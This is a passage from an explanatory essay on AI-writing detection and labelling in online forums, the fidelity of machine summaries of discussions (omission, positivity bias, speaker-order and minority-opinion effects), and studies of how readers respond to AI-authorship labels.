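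Careless authors disclosed too little. The moderators found low-effort machine-written posts that opened by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. A note about AI could therefore appear above a careful post by a person or an unedited one by a machine, and readers could not tell which from the note. People who wanted to avoid machine text could end up skipping the most scrupulous authors.

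### Automatic labels

On 3 July 2026 the EA Forum stopped requiring authors to disclose anything. It now scans each post with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and gives it one of four labels:

| What the scan suggests | Label |
|---|---|
| Little or no machine writing | None |
| Some machine writing | "Partly AI-written" |
| More machine writing than human | "Mostly AI-written" |
| Almost all machine writing | "~Entirely AI Written" |

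The moderators used broad bands so that the labels would not depend on Pangram being exactly right. They also set the boundaries so that a post with a small amount of machine text may get no label. Authors can see their label before publishing and can ask the moderators to change it. The site does not label comments, though the moderators would like people to disclose AI use there.

Besides labels, the policy relies on moderators, who move poor or off-topic posts off the front page and expect nearly all fully machine-written posts to be among them. A reader who browses only the front page will therefore see few posts with the strongest label, because a moderator has already chosen not to show them there.

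Other sites use Pangram differently. The newsletter platform Substack shows an estimate only when a reader asks for a scan, and only for texts of more than 100 words, as Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026) reports. Authors can challenge or remove a result they think is wrong, and can describe how they work in their own words. The forum of OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made world map, is stricter. Moderators there may delete AI-generated posts and use Pangram to identify them, according to the OpenStreetMap community forum's *Reminder of AI and chatbot policy on the forum*. A mistake by Pangram could therefore get an author's post deleted there instead of just labelled, as on Substack.

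### How AI detectors work

A site that generates its own summaries can label them as machine-written without using an AI detector. It needs a detector only for text that people submit. Detectors look for statistical patterns in that text, commonly in one of two ways.

One is to measure how predictable the words are. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and usually picking a likely one, while people make more unusual choices. A detector can use its own language model to work out how surprising a text is, a quantity called perplexity:

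perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p)

Here N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model assigned to each word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which is more likely to come from a machine. But people who use common words and simple sentences, as many do when writing in a second language, will also score low. So will a famous speech that appeared many times in the model's training data.

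The other way is to train a program on many texts by people and by language models until it can tell them apart. The program gives each new text a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold for calling a text machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also falsely accuses more people. Training requires writing known to come from people, which is becoming scarce. Rosa Del Mar (2026) reports that Pangram expects to rely more on texts from before 2023, because so much recent writing online contains machine text.

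Detectors can flag human text as machine-written (a false positive) or miss machine-written text (a false negative). Pangram reports a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for its own detector, and a false negative rate of about 1% for text taken straight from a model. It acknowledges that the detector does worse when someone has instructed the model to avoid detection. The EA Forum's moderators found Pangram's scans "remarkably accurate", but they gave no numbers and had only their own reading and the authors' word to compare the scans with.

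### How often a label is wrong

When people write most of the posts, even an accurate detector produces many wrong labels, just as fairly skilled readers make many false accusations. Suppose machines wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, and a detector catches 95% of machine text but wrongly flags 1% of human text. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and nine human ones, so nine of its 104 labels, or about 9%, would be wrong.

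In general, if p is the share of posts that machines wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its rate of false alarms, then

share of labels that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens to the same detector on forums with more or less machine text.

| Machine-written posts per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Human posts wrongly labelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
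|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

On the forum with the least machine text, a detector's label is right no more than about half the time. A detector that seems reliable on a site with a lot of slop may therefore be unfair on a site that has kept it out.

If Pangram's own rate is right, it would almost never label a human post as machine-written. With 100 machine-written posts in every 1,000, it would wrongly label about one human post in every 11,000 posts, compared with nine in every 1,000 for the detector in the example. A site that plans to delete posts or ban people based on a scan needs to know which figure is closer to the truth for its own users.

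A community can partly check how often a detector raises false alarms by scanning posts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People wrote nearly all of these, so almost any alarm is false. But confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many posts. If a detector raises no alarms on 1,000 of them, the community can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 posts with no alarms. The test also can't measure how often the detector wrongly flags people who have since picked up phrases from chatbots.

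Machine text that detectors miss is harder to measure, because the people who hide it best don't come forward. Detectors have particular trouble with forum comments, as in the study of help-seeking on Reddit, because short texts give them little evidence. A site that labels only long posts avoids many of these mistakes, but it leaves most of what people write in a discussion unlabeled.

An overall error rate can also hide who is most affected by the errors. Suppose that people writing in their second language account for 100 of the 900 human posts in the first example, and for six of the nine false alarms. Their false alarm rate is then 6%, compared with less than 0.4% for everyone else, while the overall rate is still 1%. These figures are invented, but a forum that checks only the overall rate would miss such a difference.

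A scan can also mislead when it correctly detects that AI edited a text. A member of the OpenStreetMap forum immediately asked whether the scan would treat AI-corrected posts as AI-generated. On Hacker News, dang found that using a grammar checker is often enough to draw suspicion to a comment. Calling such a comment partly machine-written would be accurate, but many readers would think its ideas came from a machine.

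### Labels as a stigma

Writers who use AI well have reason to fear labels, because readers may judge a post by its label before reading it. One EA Forum commenter thought that requiring disclosure at the top of a post implied that AI use was "kind of bad". Authors might then work in a way that avoids the label, even if it makes their posts worse. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites studies in which AI labels made people more sceptical of articles and less willing to share them.

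The moderator who wrote the policy admitted that he wanted to slightly discourage people from using AI for final drafts. He thought avoiding AI would rarely make a post worse. The label was therefore never meant to be neutral, which weakens the claim that it only informs readers. Still, a community may be entitled to discourage something it doesn't want to forbid.

Nick Laing, a member who wanted clear labels, compared them to the ingredients list on packaged food, since people may want to know what is in their food whether or not it is bad for them. Another member replied that buyers need the list because they can't see what is in the food, whereas readers can see every word of a post and judge it. That reply works if readers care only about the quality of the argument, but Laing also wanted to know whom he was talking to, which he can't learn from the text alone.

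Labels can mislead readers about unlabelled posts too. RMIT mentions a "boomerang effect", in which people assume that anything without a label must be real. In the first example, 896 posts have no label and machines wrote five of them, so the assumption would usually be right, but those five would gain undeserved credibility. The EA Forum also deliberately leaves some posts with a little machine text unlabelled.

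The stigma may not last. The same moderator suggested that, as models write better, readers may come to prefer posts that an AI has checked. A notice that puts readers off in 2026 could then attract them, although it would need to be more specific than "AI-written" about what the AI did.

### Mixed writing

A yes-or-no label can't describe a post that a person and a model wrote together. One EA Forum member described writing a complete draft of a short story, having Claude redraft it, and then combining the best parts of both versions. Calling the story either "AI-written" or "human-written" would be wrong. The Forum's bands are better because they allow "partly AI-written", but they don't show readers which parts came from Claude. LessWrong's marked blocks do, which matters when a sentence reports what the author saw or felt.

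Bands also measure only who wrote the words, so they can mislead readers who want to know whether a post is reliable. As another member pointed out, someone could accept a chatbot's faulty research, write it up in their own words and get no label, while someone who did the research, checked the reasoning and went through many drafts with a model could be labelled "mostly AI-written".

Laing answered that readers can find bad research for themselves and vote it down, but can't tell whose words they are reading. He is right that votes can't reveal who wrote a post, but too hopeful that readers will catch bad research, since a mistake in a table of statistics is at least as easy to miss as a change of style. A reader who wants to know about both the research and the writing needs the author's account as well as the detector's result. The new policy still allows authors to describe how they used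 AI, but no longer requires it.

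## Whether machine summaries represent a discussion faithfully

Readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote a summary, but not whether the summary is right. That depends on its fidelity, which is how accurately it reports what people said, who said it and in what proportion. Four kinds of fault can reduce fidelity, and a summary of the Mill Road thread could contain any of them.

| Fault | Example | How a reader could find it |
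|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "One shopkeeper expects to lose half her customers." Nobody wrote this. | Look for the claim in the comments |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the bus driver's account of two collisions. | Read every comment |
| Distorted proportion | "Residents are evenly divided." In fact, six favour the lane and three have objections. | Count the comments on each side |
| Changed tone | "Terrifying" becomes "some safety concerns". | Compare the wording |

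Invented content is the easiest error to detect, because a checker only has to compare each sentence of a short summary with the comments. Omissions are much harder to find because the summary doesn't show what is missing. Researchers measure the two separately, using precision for the share of a summary that the comments support and recall for the share of the comments' content that reaches the summary. For example, "Several people commented on a bicycle lane" has perfect precision but almost no recall. Neither measure fully captures proportion, since a summary can describe both sides correctly and still imply that commenters were evenly split when they weren't.

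Changes of tone are harder to measure, but readers notice them. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), a study of AI tools for analysing forum discussions, participants found that machine summaries left out details of the human voice that they used to decide whom to believe. They distrusted comments that sounded cynical or like trolling, and some skipped anything "phrased in almost a bad faith way". If a summary rewrites cynical and sincere comments in the same neutral tone, its readers can no longer tell them apart.

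### What a sample leaves out

Some systems summarise only a selection of the comments, and a minority can disappear at that point, before the model has written a word. Suppose that 5% of commenters hold a certain view and the system picks n comments at random. The chance that it picks none of theirs is

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which is about 36% for 20 comments and 5% for 60. Rarer views need much larger samples.

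| Share of commenters who hold the view | Chance that 20 comments miss it | Chance that 60 miss it | Chance that 300 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Almost none |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |

A small sample also distorts proportions. A view that 5% of people hold should appear once in a sample of 20, but it appears exactly once in only 38% of samples. In 26% of samples it appears at least twice, which makes it look at least twice as common as it is. Even a perfect summary of such a sample could therefore misrepresent the discussion.

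The simplest remedy is to give the model every comment, and current models can read a thousand short ones at once. If a system has to select, it can do better than picking at random. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares selection methods using ideas from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. One standard, justified representation, applies when a system picks k opinions to represent n people. In any group of at least n/k people who all support the same opinion, at least one person must support one of the k opinions picked.

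With seven opinions on the list, the rule protects groups of about 14% or more. Protecting a group of 5% requires a list of 20. Two very popular opinions can be enough to satisfy the rule, which leaves the system free to fill the other five places with any opinions. A stricter rule, balanced justified representation, is meant to prevent this by having each selected opinion represent an equal share of the participants.

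None of these rules would ensure that a summary includes the bus driver's comment. In a thread of 400 comments she would be a group of one, and a random sample of 20 would include her comment only one time in 20. Rules about fair shares are based on how many people are in each group, but her comment matters because of what she saw.

### How Weibo's summaries became more cheerful than its users

A summary can be skewed by which posts it draws on and by how it is written, and data from Weibo make it possible to examine the two separately. In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected Weibo's machine summaries of 2,421 hashtags that trended in November 2024, the 22,172 posts Weibo used to write them, and a total of 644,485 posts under those hashtags. On average, Weibo used about nine of 266 posts per hashtag. Nine posts picked at random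 would miss a view held by 5% of users about 63% of the time.

Liu and Zhang had software score the sentiment of every text on a scale that runs from about −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

| Text | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts that Weibo selected | 0.45 |
| Weibo's summaries | 1.04 |

The selection raised the average by 0.06 and the writing raised it by another 0.59, so about nine-tenths of the shift came from the writing.

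The evidence on selection is weaker than it looks. Liu and Zhang report that the selected posts differed significantly from the full set for 80% of the hashtags (1,939 of 2,421). But any nine posts are likely to differ somewhat from the 266 they came from, and the test treated the typical sentiment of those nine as an exact figure. If sentiment followed a bell curve and every hashtag had 266 posts, nine posts chosen at random would also differ significantly on this test about three-quarters of the time. The small rise from 0.39 to 0.45 is better evidence that Weibo favoured positive posts.

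The evidence for an effect of the writing is much stronger. The average gap between a summary and its own source posts was 0.59, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The scoring software may explain some of this gap, since it could rate a smooth paragraph as more positive than a slangy post that expresses the same opinion, but its scores would have to be badly wrong to explain all of it.

Weibo may also be an unusual case. Liu and Zhang noticed that it tended to select posts by verified institutions and accounts with many followers, which are likely to be more upbeat than the average user. They also point to the Chinese government's long campaign to fill the internet with "positive energy". A town forum in another country would have neither influence, so the shift there may be a different size. The forum could still check its own summaries the same way, by scoring them against the original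 comments.

### Three thousand opinions and eighteen models

Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how well summaries cover individual opinions, in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. They wrote ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how people would change tipping, and collected opinions from 300 people in the United States on each, for a total of 3,000. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions, which varied in size.

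Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary on four points: how well it reflected their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The model had not been given their opinions to summarise, so a low mark for representativeness could mean either that the summary had left out their view or that nobody in the first group had shared it.

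Zhu and colleagues needed to automate the judging, because scoring every summary against every opinion takes a huge number of judgements. The best ordinary language model had a correlation of only about 0.20 with human judgements across all the measures, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its correlation with the human judgements was about 0.48, and it took 0.03 seconds per judgement.

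The trained judge's correlation of 0.48 with people's marks for representativeness is moderate, and accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest comes from differences between people, since only one person judged each pairing of an opinion and a summary, and two people with the same opinion might give different marks. The judge is therefore a poor guide to whether a summary satisfies a particular person, but it can be useful for averages over thousands of opinions, where random errors mostly cancel out.

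The researchers used this judge to score 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged only from 0.550, for a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen3, to 0.622, for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Eleven of the 18 did better on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, probably because open questions draw a wider range of answers.

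### Two kinds of minority

To test how well summaries represent people with minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each writer whether their opinion differed from most Americans', and counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model represented the minority less well in its summaries than it represented other people. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs (about two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI (about one-sixth of a point).

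People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also used software to find unusual opinions. It turned each opinion into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar opinions lie close together. It then picked out the 10% of opinions that lay furthest from their neighbours on the same side of the tariff question, or on the same theme in the AI question. These opinions also scored lower for most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

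A small group might score lower just by chance, so the researchers also picked groups of the same size at random and found a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002. When they repeated the comparison on all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 for unusual opinions and 0.001 for the random groups. The gap for unusual opinions was similar for every model.

The two methods picked out largely different people, and fewer than one in ten of the opinions that either method counted as a minority were counted by both. People who felt that they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly about common ideas. One was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, as many others did. The software picked out opinions whose writers didn't think of themselves as unusual, such as the claim that tariffs restart conversations about race, or an account of using AI to help brew kombucha.

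The bus driver resembles the second group. Other people on Mill Road also oppose the lane, but nobody else gives her reason. If a forum tried to protect minorities by having its summary mention every side of the argument, the summary could still leave out her reason, since "a few worry about parking and traffic" already covers her side.

The gaps are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the judge might mark down vague or odd opinions whatever the summary contained, which would produce a gap even if the summaries were fair. The random control can't rule this out, because opinions picked at random are no vaguer or odder than the rest. Asking the minority writers to rate the summaries would be a better check. Second, it is unclear how large a gap is too large. A one-page summary of 1,000 opinions that gave each view its fair share of space would have no room for the kombucha. Still, the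 models covered unusual opinions somewhat worse than common ones, and choosing a different model made little difference.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as having demonstrated sensitivity to input order, but the study's results contradict this. The researchers tested whether a comment's place in the list affects how well the summary covers it, using two models and lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. The scores varied with no consistent pattern, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias. The study's introduction nevertheless lists "order bias" among the faults it identified.

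### Speaking in the middle of a debate

Position does seem to matter when a summary has to report who said what. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches in total.

They first showed that BERTScore, a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, can score a wrong summary above a correct one. In their example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. BERTScore gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, but only 0.62 to a correct summary in different words. It compares the summary with the debate as a whole, and the swapped summary still contains all the same opinions.

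The researchers fixed this by scoring each speaker separately. Another model reads only the summary and extracts everything attributed to one speaker, and BERTScore then compares the result with that person's actual speech. If the summary doesn't mention the speaker, the score is 0. The swapped summary fell to 0.50 under this method, below the correct paraphrase at 0.56. Three experts checked a sample of the extracted passages and judged 96% of them accurate.

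Cunningham and colleagues then fitted a curve to show how a speaker's score depended on when they spoke. The table gives the scores that their published equation predicts for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last. These scores are not marks out of 1, since even the faithful summary of the doughnut debate scored only 0.77.

| Model | One-step summary: first, middle, last | Stepwise summary: first, middle, last |
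|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

In one-step summaries, the two Claude models strongly favoured early speakers, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 came closest to representing all speakers equally. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not remove the bias. It made GPT-5's summaries worse for every speaker, lowering the middle speaker's predicted score from 0.42 to 0.28.

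Changing the procedure worked better. In the stepwise version, which the researchers call hierarchical summarisation, the model works in three stages:

1. It summarises each speech on its own, under fixed headings for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals.
2. It combines all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and so on.
3. It combines those into a summary of the debate.

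The first stage handles each speech separately, so the model gives its full attention even to those from the middle of the debate. An average debate of 25 speeches therefore takes about 30 requests to the model instead of one. The method also redistributes attention more than it increases it. With Claude Sonnet 4, middle speakers gained 0.09 and first speakers lost 0.08. On a forum, the first stage would reliably pick up the bus driver's evidence, but the second could still drop it when combining her argument with everyone else's.

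Two other biases remained with the stepwise method. One affected speakers of languages with less text online, such as the smaller EU languages, who were represented less faithfully than English speakers. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, some of which had been made through a third language. The size of this bias is uncertain because the researchers had few speeches in these languages and their scoring software handles them less well, but it was smaller than the effect of speaking order.

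The summaries also included more of what speakers from left-of-centre parties had said, most clearly when Claude models wrote them. The difference in how accurately they reported each party was much less marked, so a reader who checked every sentence might find no errors and still miss the imbalance.

Zhu and colleagues probably found no order effect because their test gave an opinion a good score if the summary contained it, whoever it came from. If the model overlooked comment 500 but picked up the same view from comment 12, the opinion in comment 500 still scored well. When the model overlooks a member of parliament's speech, a similar speech by someone else can't make up for it, because the summary has to name her. Other comments can stand in for most comments in a long thread, but not for the bus driver's.

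### Complaints that models have outgrown

In early 2024 Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, had Amazon Web Services test whether Llama2-70B, a language model Meta released in 2023, could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model was told to find references to ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, with page numbers and context. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority did the same task, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

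Five other employees marked the summaries without being told that a machine had written some of them, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reported that the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the model's scored 35. The markers found the model's summaries "wordy and pointless" in places. The summaries included false information, missed key points and emphasised odd details. The markers thought using them might create more work, since someone would have to check the facts and the original was sometimes clearer.

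ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the summaries were bland but not misleading, but Amazon's draft report found some misleading information in them. The trial report also warned against reading too much into the result, in a passage quoted in Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators’ Jobs Easier, For Now*. The trial tested one model, at one point in time, on one kind of document, and the testers spent only a week improving the instructions.

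Models soon improved on several of these points. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* compared four AI tools on transcripts of local government meetings. Fewer than 1% of the facts in the summaries by ChatGPT-4o, the best of the four, were invented or wrong. Newer, stronger models have since replaced it. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) checked a model's reading of city council meetings and found its vote counts highly accurate. The two disagreements came from an unclear column order, not miscounting.

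Companies have had to make their tests harder as a result. Since 2023, Vectara has published a ranking of models by how often they invent content. It replaced its original test with one meant to be difficult for models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model summarises a set of articles that the company keeps private. Software has to judge the summaries, and it also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara's researchers, describes the limits of their earlier detector and proposes a judge that uses examples of invented content labelled by people.

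Complaints that machine summaries ramble, miss obvious references or are full of made-up facts apply to the models of 2023, not those of late 2026. Invented content still occurs, but it is now rare enough that a reader is more likely to be misled by what a summary leaves out. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, long summaries contained more invented content than short ones, and one of the Wikipedia editors caught Gemini 2.5 Pro making mistakes about Genghis Khan.

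Progress on omission is harder to judge. The accuracy rankings don't measure it, and the studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 treated speakers fairly evenly, which suggests that better models may reduce the problem of position. But in the study by Zhu and colleagues, the strongest models under-represented unusual opinions about as much as the weakest did. Better models alone may not fix this, because a short summary has to leave something out, and the rarest opinions are the obvious choice.

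### How people do at the same task

A person's summary can have all four faults too, so the fair comparison is between a machine and the person who would otherwise write the summary. The two large studies scored only machine summaries, so they cannot be used to make this comparison. Smaller studies comparing machines with people have had mixed results.

All four tools in the Columbia Journalism Review test were less accurate than people at long summaries. But the tools took about a minute on each summary, while the people took three to four hours, and few forums could find volunteers to spend that long on every thread.

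The older evidence on fairness favours machines. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) measured how often and how badly 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews under-represented some of the opinions. The human summaries did worse than those by GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. However, the human writers may not have been trying to represent every opinion fairly, and a club secretary who knows that both sides will read the minutes has more reason to be careful.

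The study of council meetings compared lists of topics instead of finished summaries. Research assistants listed 133 issues from seven meetings, and the model listed 131. The lists had 102 issues in common, so the model found 77% of what the assistants found. Most of the 31 it missed were routine, such as approving payments or announcing a closed session. The model also listed 29 issues that the assistants had not, but 18 of these came from a single meeting whose recording was split across several videos. The comparison uses the assistants' list as the standard, so it provides little information about issues they missed.

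*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) had a model write short statements intended to bridge the differences within each of six Swiss political parties on 12 proposals put to popular votes. These statements covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's own press releases did, though the gap varied by party. The result is weaker than it sounds because the judges were simulated lawmakers, which the researchers had built from legislative records. Press releases are also supposed to make a party look united, which makes them an easy comparison for statements meant to reflect its differences.

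People also disagree about what a fair summary would contain, so it is hard to score a summary against a single right answer. *When Models Disagree* (2026) examines this problem using 1,260 public comments to the US Department of Agriculture about what food shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. It argues that the usual tests can't establish whether a model's reading represents what the public submitted. It proposes looking for comments that models interpret differently, so that people can examine and challenge the readings. This could find ambiguous comments with little effort, but it would miss any fault that the models share. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, all 18 models under-represented the same kinds of opinion.

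Without a model, officials would have to summarize a large consultation themselves. Just reading Canada's 64,600 responses at one minute each would take one person about 27 working weeks. A department would have to either divide the responses among many readers, who might sort similar ones differently, or read only a sample, which could miss small groups. A model that reads every response could do better than either approach, even if it slightly under-represents unusual opinions.

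Nobody has yet tested human summarisers on minority opinions in the same way. This would be easy to do because Zhu and colleagues already have 300 opinions on each of ten questions. They could pay people to summarise them and have the same judge score the results. If the human summaries also had a gap of 0.036, the fault would lie in summarising itself, and a human summariser would not have helped the bus driver.

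## Whether readers reject the text or the label

Readers who dislike a machine summary may dislike the writing, or they may have rejected it because it was labeled "written by a language model". They can't always say which, so researchers try to vary the text and the label separately.

### Crossing the author with the label

The clearest design starts with two summaries of the same thread, one by a person and one by a language model. Some readers see each summary with its true label and others see it with the false one, which makes four groups. Suppose their average ratings on a seven-point scale are as follows:

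| | Labelled "written by a person" | Labelled "written by a language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The person's summary | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| The model's summary | 5.2 | 4.6 |

These readers prefer the model's text but dislike its label. The drop of 0.6 along each row is the label effect, because only the label changes, and the rise of 0.4 down each column comes from the text. In an experiment with only true labels, the comparison would be 4.8 with 4.6, and people would appear to write slightly better summaries.

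The label might also affect one text's ratings more than the other's. If the bottom-right figure were 4.0, the machine label would lower the rating of the person's summary by 0.6 points and the model's by 1.2, perhaps because readers who see that label look for faults that only the model's text has. Adding groups who see no label can show which label changes the ratings. If their ratings matched the right-hand column, the difference would come from the "person" label raising ratings rather than the "language model" label lowering them.

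Most experiments use only part of this design. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that label studies usually keep the true source constant, most often by using only human-made items. These studies can measure the effect of the label, but not whether machine text is any worse.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, came close to the full design. They took 30 retellings from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of versions and chose the one that better matched the intended style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

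| What the judges saw | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The midpoint between 47.8% and 61.5% is about 54.7%, close to the result without labels. The text therefore gave GPT-4 an advantage of about five points over an even split, and the labels moved people's choices by about seven points in either direction. True labels slightly more than cancelled the advantage from the text.

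The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some of those seven points may reflect a famous author's prestige. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in AI models, which had also been the more biased judges in the first test. A forum that uses a model to screen posts for quality would do well to hide the writers' identities from it.

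### How large the label effect is

The shift is smaller in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025), despite the title. The study used 25 popular questions from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "Why do bugs fly into lights?", each with a human answer and answers from four language models. For up to five questions each, 846 people chose between a human answer and a machine answer, and about half of them knew which was which.

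People chose the human answer 29% of the time when they didn't know the source and 33% when they did. Even those who knew preferred the machine's answer two times out of three. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about three points, or somewhat more after allowing for the same person answering several questions. The shift is also statistically significant in the paper's own analysis, but that analysis calculates the uncertainty by grouping people by gender, a method that needs many more groups to be reliable. The machine answers may have looked more thorough because they were longer, averaging 283 to 351 words against 265 for the human answers.

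This experiment can't show whether the machine label put people off or the human label attracted them. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?*, tested texts by professional writers, by AI alone and by each editing the other's drafts. According to the summary in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, people rated content higher when they believed a human expert had made it, but learning that AI was involved made little difference. Zhang and Gosline called this human favouritism rather than AI aversion. For a forum, it would mean that a warning label does little harm, but that readers don't give a machine summary the extra credit they would give a named person.

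The penalty is clearer for fiction and poetry. Dolan (2026) describes 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, with 27,491 people in total, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Readers rated identical text lower when they thought AI had written it. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, ratings dropped by an average of 6.2%, which would lower a 5.0 to about 4.7.

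Raj and his colleagues tried several ways to remove the penalty. They changed the genre and the narrator, gave the AI a name and a gender, and had people read about its impressive abilities first. They asked one group to judge coherence and logic instead of artistic merit. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty, and neither did saying that a person had used AI as a tool. But they collected the data between March 2023 and June 2024, when AI writing tools were newer to most readers.

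A lower rating doesn't always change what people do. Abel studied 654 people who read part of a short story and could then give up some of their pay, or do some typing, to read the rest. Swedin (2025) explains in *Findings on Preferences Between Human and Artificial Data Summaries* that ChatGPT had written the story in the style of the author Jason Brown, and that half the readers believed Brown had written it. The AI label lowered ratings of the story but had no detectable effect on reading time or on how much money or work people offered. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

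Averages also hide differences between readers. In Swedin's own test of 16 pairs of short data summaries, on topics such as ice cream sales at different temperatures, women without a scientific or technical education tended to prefer the human summaries, while men with such an education tended to prefer the machine's.

### Who loses trust when AI use is disclosed

A label can do more harm to the person who posts a text than to the text itself. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less because others saw that use as less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected that AI had been used. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

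*The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* (Rae, 2024) measured readers' opinions of the content separately from their opinions of its creator. Participants read human-written news, travel advice, health information and jokes, which were labelled as the work of a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. When participants believed AI was involved, they thought less of the creator and were less satisfied, but they judged the content the same. If this holds for summaries, readers could think less of an administrator who honestly discloses AI use, even if they think the summary is just as good.

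Trust in a text also depends on who readers think wrote the texts around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought the set included both human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the "Replicant Effect". Forums usually contain both kinds of text, so experiments that give every text the same label may underestimate how much an AI label lowers trust there.

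### Research abstracts with and without labels

Specialist readers can react differently. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 people with training in machine learning, all of whom had used language models. The participants read abstracts of research papers that predated ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the researchers' original, a rewrite by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same model wrote from the full paper.

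Readers who had to guess the source were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They recognised only three of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts and took 20 for human work. Some of the clues they relied on misled them. One reader praised a machine-written abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher", and another attributed a person's awkward academic English to a language model.

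The table shows average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, for the group that had to guess the source and the group that knew it.

| Abstract | Source hidden | Source shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| Rewritten by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |

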